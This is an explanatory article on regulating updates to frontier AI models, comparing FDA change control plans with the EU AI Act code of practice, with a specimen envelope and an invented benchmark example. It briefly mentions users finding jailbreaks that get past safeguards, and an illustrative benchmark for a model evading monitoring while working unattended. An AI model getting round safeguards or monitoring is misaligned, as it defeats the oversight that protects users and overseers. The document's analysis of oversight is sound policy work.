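# Pre-authorized change envelopes for general-purpose and frontier AI models

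## What a pre-authorized change envelope is, and how frontier models change after release

A change envelope is a class of product updates that the maker describes in advance, along with tests and limits, and may later release without a new full assessment. The envelope is pre-authorized if a regulator has approved the description beforehand. The idea comes from medical devices. The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before they go on sale, and a significant change ordinarily requires another review. This process works better for a hip implant than for software that its maker retrains on new data every few months. FDA's solution is a document called a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

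General-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, present the same difficulty on a larger scale. One model writes code, answers medical questions and operates other software, and its developer keeps changing it after release, often many times a year. Frontier models are the most capable of these models at a given time. Their developers usually carry out a full assessment, a complete study of the risks, before the first release. Developers and regulators have yet to agree on what should happen at each later update. An update here means any deliberate change to a released model or the system around it, whether or not it changes the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

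### The device plan

A manufacturer generally needs a new authorization when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or when it alters the intended use, meaning the purpose, users and setting for which FDA authorized the device. FDA proposed the PCCP in 2019 so that manufacturers could avoid repeated submissions. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's client alert, dates the first plans to as early as 2020. Congress wrote the mechanism into statute only in December 2022.

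FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), final guidance issued that December, recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The August 2025 edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts. The guidance makes recommendations, but the underlying statute is binding.

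In the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists each planned change and the reason for it. FDA wants a short list of changes, each specific enough to test, so an open-ended promise to improve the model would not qualify. The manufacturer also states whether updates will be automatic or manual, how often they will come, and whether every device will get the same version or each hospital its own.

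The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make and test those changes. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the update procedure. The manufacturer keeps its test data separate from its training data. It compares the modified device with the last modified version, which would catch a sudden drop in performance, and with the original, which would catch a gradual decline across many small updates. The manufacturer also sets acceptance criteria in advance, which are the test results an update must reach before release. If an update misses them, and the manufacturer cannot trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, it records the failure and does not release the update. The protocol also covers what the manufacturer will tell users about the change, how it will monitor the device afterwards and, where applicable, how it would roll an update back.

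In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change against the unmodified device. It must also explain how the changes affect one another and what the cumulative effect of making them all would be.

FDA authorizes the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with the device. As long as the manufacturer follows the plan, it documents each change in its own records and ships it. If it departs from the plan, it will probably need a new submission, and selling the altered device without one can lead to seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan also generally requires a new review. A PCCP covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission, because trivial changes don't need FDA's permission.

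One of FDA's hypothetical cases shows which changes a plan covers. Software in an intensive care unit reads signals such as blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity, the share of real episodes the software catches, stays within a set margin of the original device's. In the first version of the case, the retrained model gives fewer false alarms and its sensitivity stays within the margin, so the manufacturer releases the update without a new submission. In the second version, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to claim this as a use of the device, but it must make a new submission to FDA because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

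In that second case, the new ability was an unintended by-product of retraining, and the device falls outside the plan because the manufacturer wants to claim that ability. Users of a general-purpose model can find and exploit a new ability whether or not the developer claims it.

A change can also fall outside the envelope even if the plan lists it. In FDA's ventilator example, the manufacturer retrains its software for a patient group named in the plan, but it needs a new submission because it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol.

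Regulators elsewhere have adopted the same outline. *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2023), published by the British medicines regulator MHRA, sets out five guiding principles agreed with the FDA and Health Canada. Changes stay within the device's original intended use, and the manufacturer needs a way to detect a change that misses its performance criteria and then stop or revert it.

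### The European counterpart

The European Union's AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants and safety components of certain regulated products. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Under the same paragraph, if a system continues to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical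 documentation.

This closely resembles a PCCP, except that FDA staff read a PCCP before they authorize it. For many high-risk systems under the AI Act, the provider conducts the conformity assessment itself, so a planned change can take effect without any official having seen the plan.

The rule also covers high-risk systems, not general-purpose models as such. The Act covers those models in a separate chapter, which requires developers to document them and, for the most capable, to assess and reduce systemic risks. That chapter contains no conformity assessment in which a developer could predetermine changes. The developer of a general-purpose model therefore cannot rely on the rule for the model, though a company that builds the model into a hiring tool may be able to rely on it for the tool.

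### How a released model changes

FDA wrote much of its guidance with retraining in mind, since most of the plans it had reviewed were for machine-learning devices. Generative AI products can change in more ways. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists updates to the underlying model, prompts, retrieval strategies, guardrails, orchestration logic and user interface. For frontier models, the list should also include the amount of computing power used for each answer.

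The six classes of change below differ a good deal in how quickly a developer can ship and reverse them. The timings assume the model runs on the developer's own servers. They are order-of-magnitude estimates inferred from the work involved, not measurements.

| Update | What it alters | Time to ship | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| New post-training run | The weights, through further training after the main run; can change behaviour widely and add capability | Weeks to months, with testing | Hours to days, if the old weights are still at hand |
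| Safety fine-tune | The weights, through a smaller run aimed at particular behaviour, such as refusing certain requests | Days to weeks | Hours to days, as above |
| System prompt edit | The standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message | Minutes to hours | Minutes to hours |
| New classifier | A separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks some of them | Days to weeks to build; minutes to adjust its threshold | Minutes to hours |
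| New tools or scaffold | The software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts (also called a harness) | Days to weeks | Minutes to hours |
| More inference compute | How long the model works on an answer, or how many attempts it makes | Minutes to hours where it is a setting, longer if it needs new hardware | Minutes to hours |

Only post-training and safety fine-tuning alter the weights. Both work in much the same way. The developer shows the model examples or rewards some of its outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the weights accordingly. A safety fine-tune differs from a general post-training run mainly in the developer's aim and the size of the run. Since the model uses the same weights for every task, a fine-tune aimed at one behavior can also change others.

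The other four classes of update don't change the weights, so a regulator that watched only for new weights would miss them. Some can matter a great deal. For example, a model that could previously only write text can act on what it writes once it has a browser and a command line. Removing a safeguard (a measure that limits harm), such as a classifier, is also an update, as is raising the threshold at which the classifier blocks a request.

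The effort that goes into a change is a poor guide to how widely it takes effect. A one-line edit to a system prompt can affect every conversation in a product within an hour, while a model produced by two months of post-training may go first to a small share of users. Version names are not a much better guide, because a developer can ship a substantial change under the old name or a slight one under a new name.

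The table does not show the limits on reversing a change. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can release a corrected version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. Even on the developer's own servers, restoring an earlier version does not undo what the model did in the meantime. For example, switching off an agent's new payment tool does not return the money it has already spent on a customer's behalf.

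Updates can also interact. A new tool and a larger compute budget may each look harmless in testing, yet together let the model finish a task it could not finish with either alone. A device maker has to consider such interactions in its impact assessment, but only for a short list of changes it knows beforehand. A frontier developer would have to consider them for a product whose weights, prompt and scaffold may all change on different schedules.

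### Has any regulator authorized one for a general-purpose model?

American device regulation offers no precedent because a company that builds a medical product on a foundation model (FDA staff's term for a model that applies broadly to many tasks) seeks FDA authorization for the product, not the model. FDA staff wrote in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), an advisory committee briefing, that foundation models are typically not made for a single product and are generally not intended for use as a medical device.

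In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA is considering several ways to control changes to these devices. They range from an entry in the manufacturer's own quality records to authorization before the change takes effect, and predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) are one possible mechanism for changes that the manufacturer can anticipate. FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for stronger monitoring and change control afterwards. It describes the paper as neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy, leaves open whether the paper's ideas would need new legal powers, and set a comment deadline of October 19, 2026.

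Part of the paper concerns changes that a supplier may make to the model underlying a manufacturer's device, a problem that no PCCP for a single device can solve alone. FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and respond to such changes, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls among the mechanisms. The agency also raises the idea of a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File", through which a model's developer would give FDA confidential information that device makers could cite in their own applications. Developers of general-purpose models would then supply information to FDA directly, but the manufacturer would still have to evaluate the finished device.

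UpDoc (2026), a clinical software company, announced in June that FDA had cleared what it describes as the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models. The clearance applies to a clinical product and does not authorize a language model for general use, let alone a class of future updates to the model.

The AI Act has no obvious place for such an envelope either, because it puts duties on developers of general-purpose models without requiring an authority's approval before release. Such authorization could still exist in another country or under another law, but neither FDA's device regime nor the AI Act provides a working example to copy.

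### Four positions

Some would extend the device approach to these models, with a regulator approving classes of update in advance, each with its own tests and limits. Others would let developers decide under their safety frameworks, their published policies on which capabilities call for which evaluations and safeguards. Supporters of government approval want an official body to clear both frontier models before release and their significant updates. Still others reject envelopes for general-purpose models because, they argue, nobody can bound what a model with no fixed use will do after a change.

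People therefore disagree about how far the effects of a small training update spread, whether dangerous-capability tests can serve as acceptance criteria for routine releases, what to do about capability gains that come without new weights, whether a safety fix should get a faster route, and who should check a developer's claim that an update was minor.

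## The case for approving classes of update in advance

Frontier developers update their models too often for anyone to fully assess every update, but some updates are important enough to need a full assessment. Requiring one for every update would also delay safety fixes. Approving updates by class could avoid these problems, because the regulator would have to study each kind of change only once.

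*Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for organizations that run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), shows what the uniform rule would look like. Whenever the supplier of the underlying model releases a new version, the organization must suspend the agent and validate it again, with no waiver for agents in the top two risk tiers. A bank could do this with some downtime. A developer with millions of users would more likely keep the old version running while it assessed the new one. If the new version fixed a safety flaw, users would remain exposed to the flaw until the assessment was over.

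Advance approval also means that the tests and passing scores are set before anyone knows the results. A developer that has spent two months on an update has a strong incentive to decide that its scores are good enough, and under an envelope it no longer makes that decision. The regulator's workload would depend mostly on the number of classes. For example, five developers with six envelopes each would submit thirty plans, however many updates followed.

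### What 143 changelogs show

The Future Society, a civil society organization, studied how often developers update their models and how much the updates matter. It examined 143 changelogs, the public notes in which developers list their changes, from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, covering October 2023 to January 2025. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, a spring 2025 post on the OECD's AI policy site, summarizes the study.

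The count averages about nine changelogs a month, nearly two per developer. If a full assessment took two months, the average developer would have three or four under way at any time.

The researchers sorted the updates into eight archetypes and mapped each to the sources of systemic risk in the EU's AI Act and its code of practice. The post does not list the eight, but it mentions updates such as longer outputs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, web search in Mistral's chatbot and a Gemini app for the iPhone. The researchers judged that 61.1% of updates could increase systemic risk, through new features, greater capability or wider deployment. Only 4.8% focused on safety and security. Updated models were also more accurate than at first release, with average gains of 10.2% on graduate-level questions and 32.3% on mathematical reasoning.

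The benchmark gains are the firmest of these findings because they rest on test scores. They show that a model can improve a good deal after release, but not which updates were responsible. A better score in mathematics is also weak evidence of whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

The 61.1% figure is a judgment about what updates could do. It includes wider deployment, so an iPhone app can count even if the model behind it stays the same. Neither percentage works out to a whole number of the 143 changelogs, so the researchers probably counted something else, such as individual changelog entries.

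A changelog can show when a developer announced a change and how it described the change, but it is weaker evidence of what the developer did. Companies like to advertise new features, while a detailed note about a patched weakness might help attackers, so the 4.8% may understate the amount of safety work.

Developers leave some model changes out of their changelogs. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine developers disclose about the models they serve. Only two published a central list showing which dated version each general model name currently refers to. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model on its servers was the one described in its safety documents. An outsider therefore cannot match an update to an evaluation, even when the developer announces the update.

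Release notes also seldom mention what got worse. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran 25 programming prompts through seven Claude models, three to five times each. Code for database queries and authentication stayed stable from one model to the next, but tasks requiring strictly formatted output often broke. One database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4, then failed a test for safe encoding the next day. The researchers suspect an unannounced infrastructure change, though with so few runs the failure could have been ordinary variation in the model's answers.

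The changelog study supports the claim that updates are frequent and gives good reason to think many are consequential, but we cannot infer from it how many made a model more dangerous.

### The three-tier proposal

The Future Society's proposal has three tiers:

1. Updates that expand capabilities, introduce new features or extend a model to new platforms trigger a comprehensive risk assessment.
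2. Minor performance improvements and updates to developer tools get a simplified assessment, or none.
3. Policy should encourage updates that improve safety.

The post also recommends that developers and policymakers set clear thresholds for reassessment, standardize documentation of all model changes and monitor how updates affect behavior over time. It cites as a precedent a draft of the European code, which offered a less demanding process for models safely derived from one already assessed.

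The first tier is too wide. Its three triggers are almost word for word the same as the three reasons the researchers gave for judging that 61.1% of updates could raise risk. If the tier covers the same updates, about three in five would still need a comprehensive assessment, which is five or six a month across the five developers. That is hard to reconcile with the complaint that updates are too numerous for full assessments.

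Pre-authorized envelopes could divide up that first tier. A developer might do one comprehensive assessment of its model with web search, and agree with the regulator on a short set of tests for later changes to the search tool. The Future Society would match the depth of assessment to the kind of update, but it leaves open whether an official should approve the classes of update beforehand.

### Size, kind and measured effect

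The simplest trigger for a new assessment would be the size of the update, measured by the computing power used in training. According to *Silent Revision* (2026), at least one developer used a fourfold increase in effective compute as the trigger in its safety framework, then replaced it with reports every three to six months.

Size is a poor criterion for classifying fine-tuning updates. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that a fine-tune typically costs less than 1% as much as the main training run, and sometimes less than 0.01%. A threshold low enough to catch these runs would catch almost everyone who adapts a model. The paper instead proposes counting fine-tuning toward a legal compute threshold only when it produces new general capabilities. It argues that fine-tuning rarely does so, but acknowledges that small amounts might sometimes be enough.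 But someone has to test the model to find out whether it has gained a new capability, and that testing is already much of the assessment.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers the same problem for companies that modify other companies' models. Its possible criteria include the amount of fine-tuning, the type of data, the cost of running the model and the gain in capability, measured as an equivalent amount of training compute. It also points out that a developer can raise risk by accident, when a legitimate improvement turns out to be useful for causing harm. The developer's purpose is therefore a poor criterion by itself.

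Other proposals are based on what the update changed. Under Abraham and Bucknall's proposal, a change in capability would trigger a new evaluation, a drift in behavior would trigger updated documentation, and a change of component, such as a new classifier, would trigger disclosure. These triggers distinguish between updates better than a size limit does, but someone still has to set the threshold for drift.

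The AI Act defines a substantial modification without giving a numerical threshold. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) illustrates this with a model whose rate of recommending urgent care fell from 29.0% to 10.8% after fine-tuning. The figures alone cannot settle whether such a drop legally requires a new conformity assessment. Under an envelope, the developer and regulator would have agreed on the largest acceptable drop before training began.

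*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that an update requires reassessing only the parts of an evaluation whose subject, conditions or assumptions it changes. Developers can often reuse task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of the system. Claims about the model's outputs need fresh evidence if the model has changed materially, and the amount of retesting should grow with the stakes and with how hard the change is to inspect.

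To apply that rule, a developer needs a precise record of what it originally tested. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) says this record should include the weights, system prompt, retrieval, filters and routing. It recommends naming the changes that would trigger reassessment, with light monitoring between fuller rounds of testing.

### Dynamic safety cases

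A safety case is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. It consists of claims, the evidence for them and the reasoning that connects the two. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long written safety cases for designs that stay mostly fixed, but a frontier model changes every few weeks, so evidence about last month's version may no longer hold. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), when and how to update a safety case after deployment was an open research question.

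Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases as an answer in 2024. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the developer links the claims in the safety case to live measurements, called safety performance indicators, and software tracks the links and helps with revisions. Suppose the safety case claims that the model refuses nearly all requests for malware. If the refusal rate falls below a set limit, the developer has to revisit that claim and whatever depends on it. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the approach on a safety case about cyber risk.

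Lee and colleagues turn the idea into a template for updates. Its top claim is "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U," and four things support it: the developer followed a formal change procedure, the new version did not score significantly worse than the old one on safety tests, the indicators stayed within limits declared beforehand, and a record shows who approved the update.

The second of these is weaker than it sounds, because a small test makes it easier for an update to pass. If a developer runs only 50 prompts, for example, a fall in refusals from 95% to 90% will not be statistically significant. A sounder rule would state the largest acceptable loss and require enough tests to rule out anything worse. Lee and colleagues do use a fixed tolerance in their one case study, in which an AI model replaced one of two human reviewers in a government purchasing process. But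 that study covered the model's introduction, not a later update, so it did not test their update template.

A change envelope specifies in advance which updates a developer may release, and a dynamic safety case helps the developer notice when the reasons for that permission no longer hold. This can happen without any update. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) gives the example of users discovering a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. An envelope whose tests predate the jailbreak may need new tests.

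### A specimen envelope

Little appears to have been written about applying the device plan to general-purpose models. The closest match is a technical paper, *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), which cites FDA's plan and the AI Act, then defines a declared change envelope for language models. Its authors know of no earlier method that would produce the evidence such an envelope needs.

The envelope below is an illustration that no regulator has approved. Its numbers are invented to show what a plan would have to specify. The envelope covers a small safety fine-tune for a model that too readily writes password-stealing software.

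| Part | Illustrative terms |
|---|---|
| Scope | One named model, in text chat. The update trains it to refuse requests for password-stealing software, including requests presented as fiction or homework. |
| Exclusions | Changes to tools, system prompt, classifiers or inference compute in the same release; training data that contains working attack code; models with published weights |
| Training limits | At most 5,000 examples, used once each; at most three updates under the envelope before the next full assessment |
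| Tests | 2,000 unseen requests within the scope; 2,000 legitimate security questions; 5,000 unrelated prompts; 1,000 requests for other serious harm that the old version refuses; the hacking section of the original dangerous-capability evaluation |
| Acceptance criteria | At least 95% refusal within the scope; at most 2 percentage points more refusals of legitimate questions; leakage below 1%, with 95% confidence; no new help with other serious harm; no hacking score above the range in the full assessment |
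| Staged release | 1% of users for one day, 10% for two days, then everyone |
| Rollback trigger | One confirmed case of serious help that the old version would have refused, or a rise of 3 percentage points in refusals of legitimate questions; the old version returns within four hours |
| Notice to the regulator | Test results and a digital fingerprint of the weights on the day of release; news of a rollback within 24 hours; failed updates in a quarterly log |

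Leakage is the share of the model's decisions to answer or refuse, among those outside the update's declared scope, that the update changes. The envelope measures leakage separately because the update is supposed to change behavior. As *Where Did the Update Go?* points out, a limit on total change would fail a successful update along with a careless one.

The confidence requirement means an update can fail even when its measured leakage is below 1%. An update that changes 30 of the 5,000 unrelated decisions passes, because the measured leakage is 0.6% and the upper confidence limit is about 0.8%. If it changes 45, the measured leakage is still only 0.9%, but the upper limit is nearly 1.2%, so it fails. The developer would also have to run the old version twice and compare the results, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on two attempts, which inflates the measured leakage.

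An average can hide the changes that matter most, because one altered decision about nerve gas could do far more harm than thirty about recipes. Requests for other serious harm therefore have their own test. Chishti and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for each category of risk for the same reason, although they admit they set their own by intuition. Even a perfect score on 1,000 requests shows only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

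Suppose a first update passes every test, and the developer releases it and files its notice. A second update also refuses the right requests, but its hacking score rises above the range in the full assessment. That update falls outside the envelope even if the developer, unlike the manufacturer in FDA's intensive care example, does not intend to claim the new ability.

Most of these tests need little computing power. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) found that a full audit of models fine-tuned with recipes like its own took minutes to hours of compute. A frontier model would presumably need more, particularly for the hacking evaluation, where the model may need tools and repeated attempts.

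Rolling back a safety fix is awkward because restoring the old weights also restores the flaw. The developer would need a temporary measure, such as a classifier that blocks requests for password-stealing software, and would have to test it with the old version before the release began. The exclusions in this specimen bar a new classifier from the same release, so the regulator would have to approve one separately.

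## The European code's lighter route for "similarly safe or safer" models

No regulator has approved an envelope like that specimen. The closest rules in force for frontier models are the European Union's, which set out when a developer must reassess a model it has changed. The European Commission published them in July 2025 as one chapter of a code of practice for general-purpose AI, drafted by independent experts. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that signs can cite it as evidence that it meets the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations).

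Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer writes a Framework, which is its general policy for assessing and reducing risk, and a Model Report, which explains why a particular model's risks are acceptable. The developer gives both to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, but does not need the office's approval before release.

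### When an update needs a full assessment

Measure 1.2 provides for a full assessment and a lighter one. In a full assessment, the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyzes each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer adds safeguards and starts again. The developer must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Model evaluations must meet the standards in Appendix 3, which call for strong elicitation (drawing out the most a model can do), qualified staff and, as a rule, independent outside evaluators. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations.

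Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter-touch evaluations, which can be automated and need not meet those standards. The developer chooses the trigger points and justifies them in the Framework. A trigger point might be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, a wider group of users, more inference compute or a new tool. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that tests AI models, has the developer test at every doubling of effective compute, after each post-training phase and before giving the model new tools. METR does not claim that following the template would reduce a developer's risks to acceptable levels.

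The developer must also monitor the model after release and take account of serious incidents. If the monitoring, an incident or a lighter evaluation reveals a problem, the developer must investigate further, with a new full assessment if necessary.

Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to state the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's justification for release would no longer hold. If the justification depends on the model being unable to break into a corporate network without expert help, the developer would list gaining that ability as a condition. These conditions could serve much like acceptance criteria, but the code does not require a test or a number. An engineer could decide whether to stop a release using a condition such as "a rise of more than five points on our hacking test," but a developer could instead write "a material rise in cyber capability," which is too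 vague for that purpose.

The Model Report also includes something like the description of modifications in an FDA plan. Under Measure 7.3, the developer outlines the techniques it expects to use on the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. The outline does not authorize those changes, even if the forecast proves accurate.

The safety margin in a developer's original assessment may give it more room to change the model. Measure 4.1 requires a margin that allows for, among other things, improvements in capability after the assessment. If the developer showed in January that the risk would stay acceptable even if the model were somewhat better at hacking, that justification may still hold after a small gain in March. The margin would then work like an envelope, except that the developer sets it itself.

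Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The examples of such grounds are, in brief:

- One of the conditions that the developer listed under Measure 7.2 has come about.
- The model's capabilities, its tendencies or the means available to it have changed materially, or will do so. Further post-training, additional tools and more inference compute can all have this effect.
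- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in a materially different way.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New findings or better test methods suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

The second ground is wide enough to cover changes that leave the weights alone.

If a deliberate change triggers the update, the developer must finish the full assessment and revise the Model Report before it makes the change available. It can reuse any part of the earlier assessment that is still appropriate. If the trigger is something the developer did not choose, such as an incident, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" instead. The developer normally has five business days after its internal sign-off to send the revised report to the AI Office. It can take up to 15 business days longer if the office considers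 it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay.

Much therefore depends on the word "materially," which the code does not quantify. The developer can release an update without a full assessment or a revised report if it concludes in good faith that the update is immaterial, which is a form of self-certification.

For each of its most capable models on the market, the developer must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, based on another full assessment. This should catch gradual change from many small updates, none of them material on its own. The developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and the means available to it have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the developer has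 identified.

### Which models qualify

Appendix 2 defines that last status by comparison with a safe reference model. A model can serve as the reference for a given risk if it meets three criteria:

1. The model was already on the market when the Commission published the chapter, or the developer has completed a full assessment, found the risks acceptable and given the AI Office the Model Report.
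2. The developer knows enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The code assumes this for the developer's own models, and for any other model if the developer has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
3. The developer has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The first criterion allows an old model to serve as a reference even if nobody has assessed it under the code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance. A reference model that old could be useful for a small, cheap model but is of little use for a new flagship, which will usually be more capable than anything on sale in mid-2025.

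The developer then compares the new model with the reference. The new one may count as similarly safe or safer for a given risk if:

1. The developer does not foresee a materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to that risk. The developer can disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
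3. The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to expect one.

The developer must leave a margin for measurement error and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. Even so, much of the comparison depends on whether lightweight benchmarks can detect a dangerous gain in capability. The developer explains its reasoning in the Model Report.

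Because the comparison is separate for each risk, a model can qualify for biological weapons and fail for cyberattack. The status brings four exemptions:

- The developer does not have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk during the full assessment.
- After release, it does not have to give outside evaluators free access to the model, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards.
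- It can skip the six-month update if the model qualifies for every identified risk.
- It does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report.

The developer must still conduct its own evaluations, write the Model Report and report serious incidents. It must also fully assess a deliberate change that materially undermines its justification. The developer is exempt from the six-month reassessment, but the other exemptions concern what outsiders can test or read, so the lighter route saves it less of its own work than the name might suggest.

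A reference model can later stop qualifying as one, for example if researchers find a way to get useful instructions for making a nerve agent from it. The developer then has six months to find another reference for the models that depended on it, or to complete everything that their "similarly safe or safer" status had allowed it to skip. It may have to act sooner. The code counts reference models as "similar models," so a serious incident involving the reference can be a reason to update the other models' reports. If the developer finds that a model's risks have become unacceptable, it must restrict the model, withdraw it or add safeguards, as necessary.

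### An invented update

Suppose a developer releases version 1.0 of a model in January, after a full assessment, and gives the AI Office its Model Report. In March, it post-trains the model on long programming tasks to produce version 1.1. The end of post-training is a trigger point under its Framework, so it runs the light benchmarks below. All the scores are invented, and the margin of error is 1.5 points.

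| Light benchmark | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 74.0 | 74.6 | +0.6 |
| Laboratory problems in biology and chemistry | 52.0 | 51.5 | −0.5 |
| Hacking exercises | 41.0 | 49.0 | +8.0 |
| Evading monitoring while working unattended | 12.0 | 12.4 | +0.4 |
| Persuasion | 63.0 | 62.7 | −0.3 |

Version 1.0 meets the criteria for a reference model. Version 1.1 probably qualifies as similarly safe for three of the four risks, if the developer knows of no other relevant difference. It does not qualify for cyberattack, where the gain is more than five times the margin of error. The developer could argue that an eight-point gain is minor, but it would also have to consider new scenarios, because a model that can work through a large program unattended might find security flaws that version 1.0 would never have reached.

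The hacking result is also good evidence of a material change in capability. Unless its January justification had already allowed for a gain of this size, the developer must complete a full assessment and update the Model Report before releasing version 1.1. It can reuse the January work on the other three risks where that work is still appropriate. It needs new tests for cyberattack and, as a rule, outside evaluators. If the tests take 20 business days, they delay users' access to a better programming assistant by about a month.

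Suppose the developer changes the training data and the hacking score rises only to 41.8. Version 1.1 may qualify as "similarly safe or safer" for all four risks, but the developer hardly needs that status. If nothing else has changed materially, Measure 7.6 does not require a full assessment, so the developer can release the update at once. The status may also excuse it from the next six-month report.

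The result is different if small gains accumulate. After ten updates that each add 0.8 points, the model scores 49.0. The developer has to compare this tenth version with version 1.0, not with the ninth, because a model released since the chapter's publication can be a reference only after a full assessment. That comparison shows the full eight-point gain. FDA's comparison with the original device guards against the same problem. The European safeguard depends on the developer repeating the comparison after each update instead of relying on the result for version 1.1.

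The "similarly safe or safer" status would matter more if the developer pre-trained a separate, cheaper model. The developer would have to fully assess that model before release, however low the scores were, but the status would exempt it from having to use outside evaluators.

### Whether an updated model is a new model

The code requires a full assessment before a developer places a model on the market. In guidelines issued eight days after the code, the Commission said that not every new version is legally a new model. If every version were, every update would need a full assessment.

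According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run. Any later development by the same provider or on its behalf, whether before or after release, "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models." The Commission adopted this broad definition because developers compress, merge and retrain models in ways that make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

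A developer could therefore do a year of post-training on one pre-trained model and sell the result under a new name, and the Commission would still treat it as the same model. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risk continues, but the automatic full assessment before first release applies only once per model. Any reassessment for later updates therefore depends on Measure 7.6 and the six-month rule.

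This seems to leave no second model to compare under Appendix 2. The code's glossary largely resolves the problem, because "model" means a single version when the code compares different models. Version 1.1 can therefore be the same model as version 1.0 under the Act and still be compared with it for the lighter route.

The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses one third of the compute used to train the original. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, confirms that the threshold applies only to these downstream companies. The original developer cannot use it to show that an update was too small to matter.

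For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be a third of that, or 2 × 10²⁵. A fine-tune that used 1% of the original compute would take 6 × 10²³ operations, only 3% of the threshold. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk drops to a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, and the same fine-tune would still be well below it. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

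A fine-tune well below the one-third threshold can remove a model's refusals. The guidelines could still cover such a case, because the threshold is only indicative and the test is whether the modification significantly changed the model. The Commission's FAQ is less precise and describes the one-third figure as the rule. A company that becomes the provider of a modified model with systemic risk takes on the corresponding safety duties and must notify the Commission.

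It may also be unclear who made the modification, because some developers let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's servers. The guidelines say that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the customer or the developer is responsible. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

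### From derived models to reference models

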